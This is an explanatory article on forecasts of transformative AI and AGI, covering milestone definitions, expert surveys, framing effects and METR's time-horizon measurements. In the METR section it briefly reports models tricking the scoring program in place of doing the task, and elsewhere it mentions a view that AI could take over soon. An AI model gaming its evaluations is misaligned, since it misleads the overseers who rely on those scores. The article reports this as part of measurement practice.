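# When transformative AI may arrive, and how far society can choose its pace

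## What is being forecast and what it would mean to choose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or proving theorems. Today's most capable AI products are general-purpose models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make them by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips. Each generation has generally been able to do much more than the last, so researchers, investors and governments have begun to ask when AI might change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Serious answers range from a year or two to more than a century.

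Whether a society can decide if powerful AI arrives depends partly on when it would arrive, since a government with twenty years can negotiate treaties and build institutions that a government with two years cannot. People often argue about whether powerful AI should exist as though a society could simply settle the point, while others expect it to arrive whatever anyone decides. Much of the confusion about both timing and choice comes from people using the same words for different events, and from hearing a single year where a forecaster meant a wide range.

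### The milestones

Transformative AI is the broadest milestone. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition. A system need not match people at everything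 to qualify; one that sped up science enormously would do so even if it could do little else.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this implies. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that mass surveillance would also fall well short of the standard, even though it might irreversibly help authoritarian governments suppress dissent. Karnofsky's list allows for surveillance, so people who share the definition can still disagree about what would meet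 it.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter and more exact milestone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) told the researchers they surveyed that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist for years while most people went on working much as before. "Every task" also includes plumbing and nursing, so HLMI requires cheap, capable robots as well as clever software. An older definition, which Karnofsky quotes, required only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, so the dates that two surveys report for "HLMI" may refer to different milestones.

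Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term, but its meaning is the least settled. Roughly, it is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, distinguishes a weak sense, general-purpose AI at about the average human level, from a full sense, AI that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, which *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers both too strict and too loose. They require general robotic skills, though a machine could do most remote office work without them, and they omit the ability to carry out long projects or to produce new scientific ideas. Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI". According to Redwood Research's *What's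 up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the White House in March 2025 that it expected systems on a par with Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

The term AGI is still useful despite this vagueness. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but can hardly locate once they are in the mist. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks we have already entered the mist. One sign of this is that *Nature* published an argument in February 2026 that existing models count as AGI.

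The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, attempts a firmer definition with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The term means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it does not cover manual work. The group also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecasters watch these milestones closely because AI that does AI research might speed up all later AI progress, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence,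 AI that far surpasses people in every domain, would come after all these milestones.

The same forecaster can give very different dates under these definitions. Ana, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks software improves quickly, robots more slowly, and companies and laws change more slowly still. For each milestone, she names the year by which she thinks it is 50% likely to have happened.

| Milestone | Ana's date | What she thinks will take the time |
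|---|---|---|
| AGI, weak sense | 2027 | Very little; models are nearly there |
| Automated Coder | 2029 | Reliability on long software projects |
| TED-AI | 2034 | Judgement and originality in research |
| HLMI | 2046 | Cheap robots with good hands |
| Transformative AI | 2055 | Rebuilding industries around the new machines |

A journalist who asks Ana when AI will "arrive" could accurately report either 2027 or 2055. The order of the table can also vary. Someone who shares all of Ana's views about software but expects AI scientists to remake industry within a few years would put transformative AI in the 2030s, ahead of HLMI.

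### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. The median is the year when F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year when F reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%, and the tails are the parts of the distribution outside that interval. The mode is the single most likely year, which can be far from the median when the distribution is lopsided. AI timelines are nearly always lopsided, because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before the present but could be delayed almost indefinitely.

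Ord examines Kokotajlo's early-2026 probability distribution for when TED-AI will arrive. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after that. Although Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, he put the remaining 24% on later dates, more than a decade away.

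These figures also show why a forecaster's date can move later without any change of mind. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 without TED-AI, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime. The 28% chance he gave to that term drops out, and the remaining 72% is rescaled to 100%. The chance for the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, about 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to roughly the start of 2033. The original distribution already implied this shift, though critics might call it moving the goalposts.

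In January 2026 several newspapers made a cruder mistake, reporting a postponement by comparing new medians with the old mode, 2027. That is the year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* correctly compares medians, which moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. This is a real delay, but a smaller one than counting from 2027 suggests.

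Everyday phrases refer to different parts of the same probability curve. "Could arrive in 2027" refers to the early tail and may mean a one-in-ten chance. "Expected in 2030" usually refers to the median, which leaves an even chance of a later date. "No earlier than 2027" means only that little probability lies before 2027; the speaker's median might be 2030 or 2090. In a sentence that Ord quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. The first claim commits him to very little, but the second is extremely strong because it leaves almost no probability for the long tail of later dates that most forecasters include.

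*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview, lists forecasting what could happen instead of what will happen among the most common errors in the field. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three to a hundred years away. He uses a demanding definition of the term, AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is at least doubling the speed of science. When asked for a one-line summary, he prefers "we don't know" to any year.

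### Forecasts that leave decisions out

Every forecast also rests on assumptions about what people will do. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to suppose that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. A conditional forecast like this gives the date of a milestone if a stated condition holds. An all-things-considered forecast must allow for the chance that the condition fails.

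A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can differ greatly from one that allows for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecaster also sees a 25% chance of an effective slowdown, which would cut the probability to 10%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10%, or 55%. Both figures are correct, but the 70% is based on how hard the technical problem is, and the 55% also includes a guess about politics.

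Forecasters have not always distinguished the two. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had been unclear. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group has since made all its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. It still calls some of these forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that its members have corrected for faults in their mathematical model, but they have not corrected for government intervention.

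In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gave at least a 10% chance that AGI will fail to arrive by 2040 because people have decided against it, for instance through a treaty with working checks. The gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038 comes partly from a disagreement about technology, partly from their different milestones, and perhaps partly from Ord counting such decisions, which Kokotajlo's group now sets aside.

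A forecast that assumes full-speed AI development is not evidence that this pace is unavoidable, because the pace is an assumption and not a finding. Similarly, a scenario in which governments act wisely doesn't show that they will. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that his group's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that it assumes the government does what the group advises.

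### What choosing would take

A society can have strong opinions about the pace of AI and still have no influence over it. It can choose the pace only if four conditions hold at the same time.

*People want a given pace.* The preference has to be specific enough to write into a rule, and general unease is too vague for that. Ord mentions a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may rise in a year, and a cap on the computing power that companies may use to have AI do AI research. He says he does not yet know where the line should go. Pacing is the usual word for deliberately slowing the most advanced development, by agreement, law or unilateral choice, without necessarily stopping it, but a wish to go faster is also a preference about pace.

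*Someone has the authority to set the pace.* A company can set its own pace, and a government can bind the companies on its territory. No institution can bind both the United States and China, so a worldwide pace would need their consent.

*That body has the means to detect and stop violations.* Suggestions include physical inspections, chips that report their location, and having each side destroy the same amount of computing hardware. Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union once sawed bombers in half on the runway and pulled the pieces apart so that the other side's spy planes could see. How much policing a rule needs depends on how many people want to break it. Ord points out that researchers largely refrain from cloning humans even though there are no inspectors in their laboratories.

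*Rivals do not fill the gap.* A country could enact a slowdown that its voters want and enforce it perfectly. If foreign companies then reached the same capabilities a few months after its own companies would have, the country would have chosen what its own companies do but barely affected how powerful AI becomes. The delay may still have some value, which depends on how far behind the rivals were.

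Different groups have the power to meet these conditions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, control the work directly, but if one holds back, a rival might do the work instead. Chip makers matter to enforcement because there are so few of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures a large share of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Ord argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that if ASML alone stopped making those machines, the world's yearly output of chips might stop growing. The American and Chinese governments have legal authority over most frontier developers, and each sees the other as its main competitor. Voters act indirectly, by electing or dismissing governments, though Ord thinks mass unemployment could one day make slowing AI a winning position in elections.

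### Two opposing assumptions

The assumption of choice is the belief that society can decide whether AI becomes more powerful. There are good reasons to believe this. Identifiable people build AI at a few companies, using equipment from even fewer suppliers, and societies have declined to pursue other feasible technologies. *Keep the Future Human* takes a similar view, arguing that society should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and explaining how.

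The inevitability claim is that more powerful AI will come whatever society decides. People who hold this view reason that the rewards are too large and there are too many competitors for restraint to last, though many of them do not welcome the prospect. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, says that people sceptical of any slowdown rely most on the rivalry and distrust between the United States and China.

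Someone who calls either belief wrong may mean that it is false, or that it is true only under conditions that do not now hold. "We can stop this" is false if no possible arrangement could satisfy all four conditions. If a treaty with reliable inspections would satisfy them, but no such treaty exists, the claim is true in the sense that a country "can" field an army it has not yet raised. The inevitability claim may likewise be true only while each side expects the other to race.

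The two beliefs also leave out a position that several forecasters hold, which is that AI will become more powerful but people may be able to affect when. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that AGI and superintelligence will eventually exist. Later that year the group was modelling how far governments could delay them by reducing the computing power available for AI development.

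## What researchers and forecasters say in surveys

Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed people who work on AI about when they expect these milestones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. This survey used the older, easier definition of HLMI. Later surveys used a more demanding definition and reached far more people, but their best-known results also fall around the middle of the century. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar groups give answers decades apart when the wording of the question changes.

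### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In the first two rounds, the team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to around 20,000 people in 2023, everyone whose contact details it could find, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk. Respondents received about $50 for roughly 15 minutes' work, and each saw a random selection of the questions.

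Alongside HLMI, the survey has a second milestone, full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the years by which the pooled answers reach 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
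| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

These figures are out of date. The 2023 survey's respondents answered in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' 2024 round, which the project had still not released in October 2025. Its subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

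The HLMI date came forward by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. The new conferences don't explain the jump, because their authors gave much the same answers as authors from the original two. Respondents changed their forecasts for particular abilities far less. Across 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, the expected date came forward by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved back. Most of those tasks were expected within a few years anyway, so their dates had little room to come forward. Even so, much of the jump may reflect a changed impression of AI as a whole in the year ChatGPT took off.

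### From three numbers to a curve

No respondent draws a full timeline. For each milestone a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a lopsided curve that starts at zero and can stretch a long way to the right. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's fitted probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to n respondents, the pooled forecast is their simple average:

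F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the median of this pooled curve.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to test how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three points. For one respondent, who gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Despite these distortions, using a more flexible curve hardly changed the pooled result.

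The method of averaging matters more. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives 10%, the simple average is 5.5%. If the first person instead answers 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. Adamczewski used the median respondent at each date instead, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement, and combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047 or 2073, depending on how the answers are combined.

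Respondents also disagree more than any single date suggests. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. They may not realise how far apart they are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some respondents were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and 44% of them answered "Not much".

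### How the wording moves the date

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain as a considered view about technology. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation too. Yet in all three surveys for which both dates are available, the date for occupations is more than sixty years after the date for tasks. Different, randomly chosen respondents answered the two questions, so no individual had to hold both beliefs. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions, so the difference must come from something in the questions.

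A framing effect occurs when the way a question is asked, rather than its subject, changes people's answers. The HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the other group received no such instruction. The other group also first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation that might be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases probably makes full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured robots when they read "occupation" but not "task", or imagined employers actually replacing their staff, even though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. The survey team does not know which explanation is right. Nobody has found a reason to think that seventy years of technical work separate the two milestones.

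A second framing effect appears within each question. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and filled in the years, while the other half received fixed years and filled in the probabilities. Adamczewski's tables give the median raw answers from 2023:

| Milestone | Asked for years: time until 10%, 50% and 90% | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
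| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

One group gave HLMI even odds of arriving within twenty years, and the other within forty. The survey team weights both groups equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate, so the 2047 estimate combines the two answers.

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a 2023 survey, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

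People whose answers vary this much with the question probably have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question suggests. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the same wording should push answers in roughly the same direction each time. In 2023, the respondents who had to supply probabilities gave later dates than the other group, putting HLMI 34 years away. That was still sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so opinion really had shifted. A cross-check also supports the HLMI date over the later one for occupations. The team asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer.

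### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, surveys the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead of drawing a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

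The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panellists considered AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform an employee at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Such a system needs no robot body, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost more than a person, so it should be easier to build than HLMI. A footnote in the publication words the milestone differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

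The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their median arrival date on the same assumption was slightly earlier, 2047.

A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be wrong, since the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To put it back in, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

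- By 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

On these figures the chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

This calculation is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose a panel has three members. Ben is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2100 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 20% chance it will arrive by 2050. Chloe's answers to the same two questions are 80% and 50%, and Dev's are 30% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 19%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%. The calculation is exact if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern is more natural, so the real panel's figures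 are probably fairly close to the calculated ones.

Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than the chance that it would exist. This gives the institute a clear way to settle the question later, but the panel could agree before AGI exists, or only some time after it does. The distinction is easy to miss. *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to the institute's report on an earlier wave, which had presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually expected 23% of panellists to say that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. Someone who thought rapid progress almost impossible could give that answer if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to choose that scenario anyway.

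### Ten, twenty-five and fifty years ahead

Straight lines between the published points give a rough reading for 2036, 2051 and 2076, to the nearest five percentage points:

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2051 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AGI (2026) | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| ESPAI, every task (2023) | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| ESPAI, tasks and occupations combined, as in Adamczewski | under 20% | 25% | 55% |

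The forecasts in these rows differ greatly over the next ten years and much less over the next fifty. Surprisingly, respondents in the first row gave their milestone a lower chance of arriving by 2036 and by 2051 than the ESPAI researchers gave theirs, even though they answered two and a half years later and their milestone is in most ways easier. This may be because LEAP includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. Asking first whether AGI will arrive at all may also have made panellists more cautious.

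Another LEAP question comes closer to transformative AI than these milestones do. It uses the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by impact, with electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at Level 10, or about a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's. Superforecasters put that combined chance at about 32%.

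This makes an agriculture-sized transformation by 2040 more likely than AGI by 2039, which the panel gave a 20% chance. One explanation is that AI could remake society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Another is that the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. The two questions may also have put people in different frames of mind, as the two ESPAI milestones may have. By contrast, the median ESPAI respondent in 2023 expected some delay between HLMI and its wider effects, giving a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

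Because LEAP keeps the same members, the institute can check whether individuals have changed their minds. It had asked the panel the same impact question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than one level.

### Groups that expect AGI sooner

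Metaculus is a forecasting site where anyone can post a probability distribution and revise it later. Its definition of AGI includes robotic skills. In February 2026, its users collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. An index that combines Metaculus with two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi, had a median of 2031 on May 23, 2026, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. The sites define AGI differently, so the index combines forecasts of different events.

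People who work on preventing AI disasters give dates similar to one another's. A February 2026 survey covered leaders and prominent thinkers at the Summit on Existential Security, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The middle half put their median date for AGI between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of respondents put their median date for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The surveys asked about different milestones and were more than two years of progress apart, but the contrast in spread is too large for these differences to explain fully. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to make a career of guarding against it, so few of them would attend such a summit.

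AI companies select their staff in a similar way. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic employees and American adults. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in believing that its products will be powerful, and many presumably joined because they already believed it. They also know more than most people about what the newest models can do, and a survey can't show how much of their expectations comes from that knowledge and how much from self-interest.

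### How far the samples can be trusted

The ESPAI sample is much broader, but 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the results may lean towards alarm. A reader commenting on Grace (2024) in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers unconcerned about AI would be less likely to open the survey.

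AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply to the concern that its risk estimates come mainly from people already worried about AI. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as everyone else. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so almost nobody quit on reaching the alarming ones. The 15% response rate is also respectable for such a long mailing list, as one review of earlier surveys implied that about 10% was typical.

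Most of this defence concerns risk, however, and a sample that is sound on risk could still be skewed on dates. The best direct evidence on dates suggests a bias in the opposite direction from the one critics worry about. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. If all groups had responded at the same rate, the pooled date would probably have been slightly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different problem, which even a full response would not fix: the field may attract people who are optimistic about its potential, and pessimists who left AI for other work were not invited to respond.

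Carelessness is another possible source of error. When the ESPAI team asked how much progress would have been lost if inputs such as funding had been halved over the previous decade, far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggested to the team that some had misunderstood. The mean answer for when full automation would reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, because a few people typed enormous numbers. Such answers have little effect on the median and the pooled curves. LEAP surveys its panel every month, so members may grow tired, and the most patient ones may not have typical opinions.

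Even attentive AI researchers are experts in building AI, but seldom in forecasting it. Superforecasters have the opposite strength, yet the two groups' conditional medians in LEAP differ by only three years. They may be right for separate reasons, or they may have read the same arguments. No one has shown that either short or long timelines go with better judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with short timelines and people with long ones did about equally well on near-term questions.

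### What researchers want, and how quickly their forecasts age

Some newer surveys ask researchers what they want as well as what they expect. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. More than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). If that majority is representative, many AI researchers would prefer a different pace from the one they are helping to set, though slowing and stopping are very different policies.

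Forecasts can also become outdated within weeks. The non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In wave 8, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

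Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a further METR report in November 2026 led many people to revise their timelines. The AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Many others remain sceptical, and commentators are more likely to hear about people who changed their minds dramatically than about people who read the report and kept their dates. But the LEAP panellists gave their AGI dates six months before the report appeared, and some might well give earlier ones now.

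## What measurements of AI progress show

Unlike surveys of what people expect from AI, tests measure what models can already do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Time horizons have grown fairly regularly since 2019, so forecasters extend the trend to estimate when transformative AI may arrive. These estimates can be no more reliable than the tests behind them, which mostly consist of computer tasks with clear right answers.

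### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which starts with a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

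The AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools such as a command line. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here slopes downwards, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve can take this form:

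p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) = 0.8, which requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes with β = 1, but only 7.5 minutes with β = 0.5, where success falls more gradually. People who quote a time horizon without its success rate can therefore give very different figures for the same model.

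A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A model's chance of success also varies widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being about 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code might do the same work much faster, so "two hours" may overstate how much of that employee's day a model could replace.

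### Doubling times and the dates they imply

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates found faster growth for recent models. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks.

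| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days |

Some of this apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time from 2024 onwards was 109 days on METR's old set of 170 tasks and 89 days on its new set of 228. With the new set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so the measured trend between the same two models became steeper.

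Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. A horizon that starts at h and doubles every d days will reach length L after d × log₂(L/h) days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, so the horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach it. That takes almost four years at 196 days per doubling, but about 22 months at 89 days.

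| Length of task for a person | If the horizon doubles every 196 days | If it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | January 2027 | July 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | February 2028 | January 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | January 2030 | November 2027 |
| Ten working years | November 2031 | September 2028 |

The two trends give dates six months apart for a week's work and more than three years apart for a decade's work. The starting point is also uncertain: METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that range alone would put the January 2030 date anywhere between September 2028 and September 2030.

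Whether the faster trend will last depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but the essay argued that growth would have to slow once it used a large share, probably in 2026 or 2027. Some readers thought growth had already slowed in the 80% horizons, which had until then risen in step with the 50% ones. But METR's November 2026 results showed no general slowdown, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

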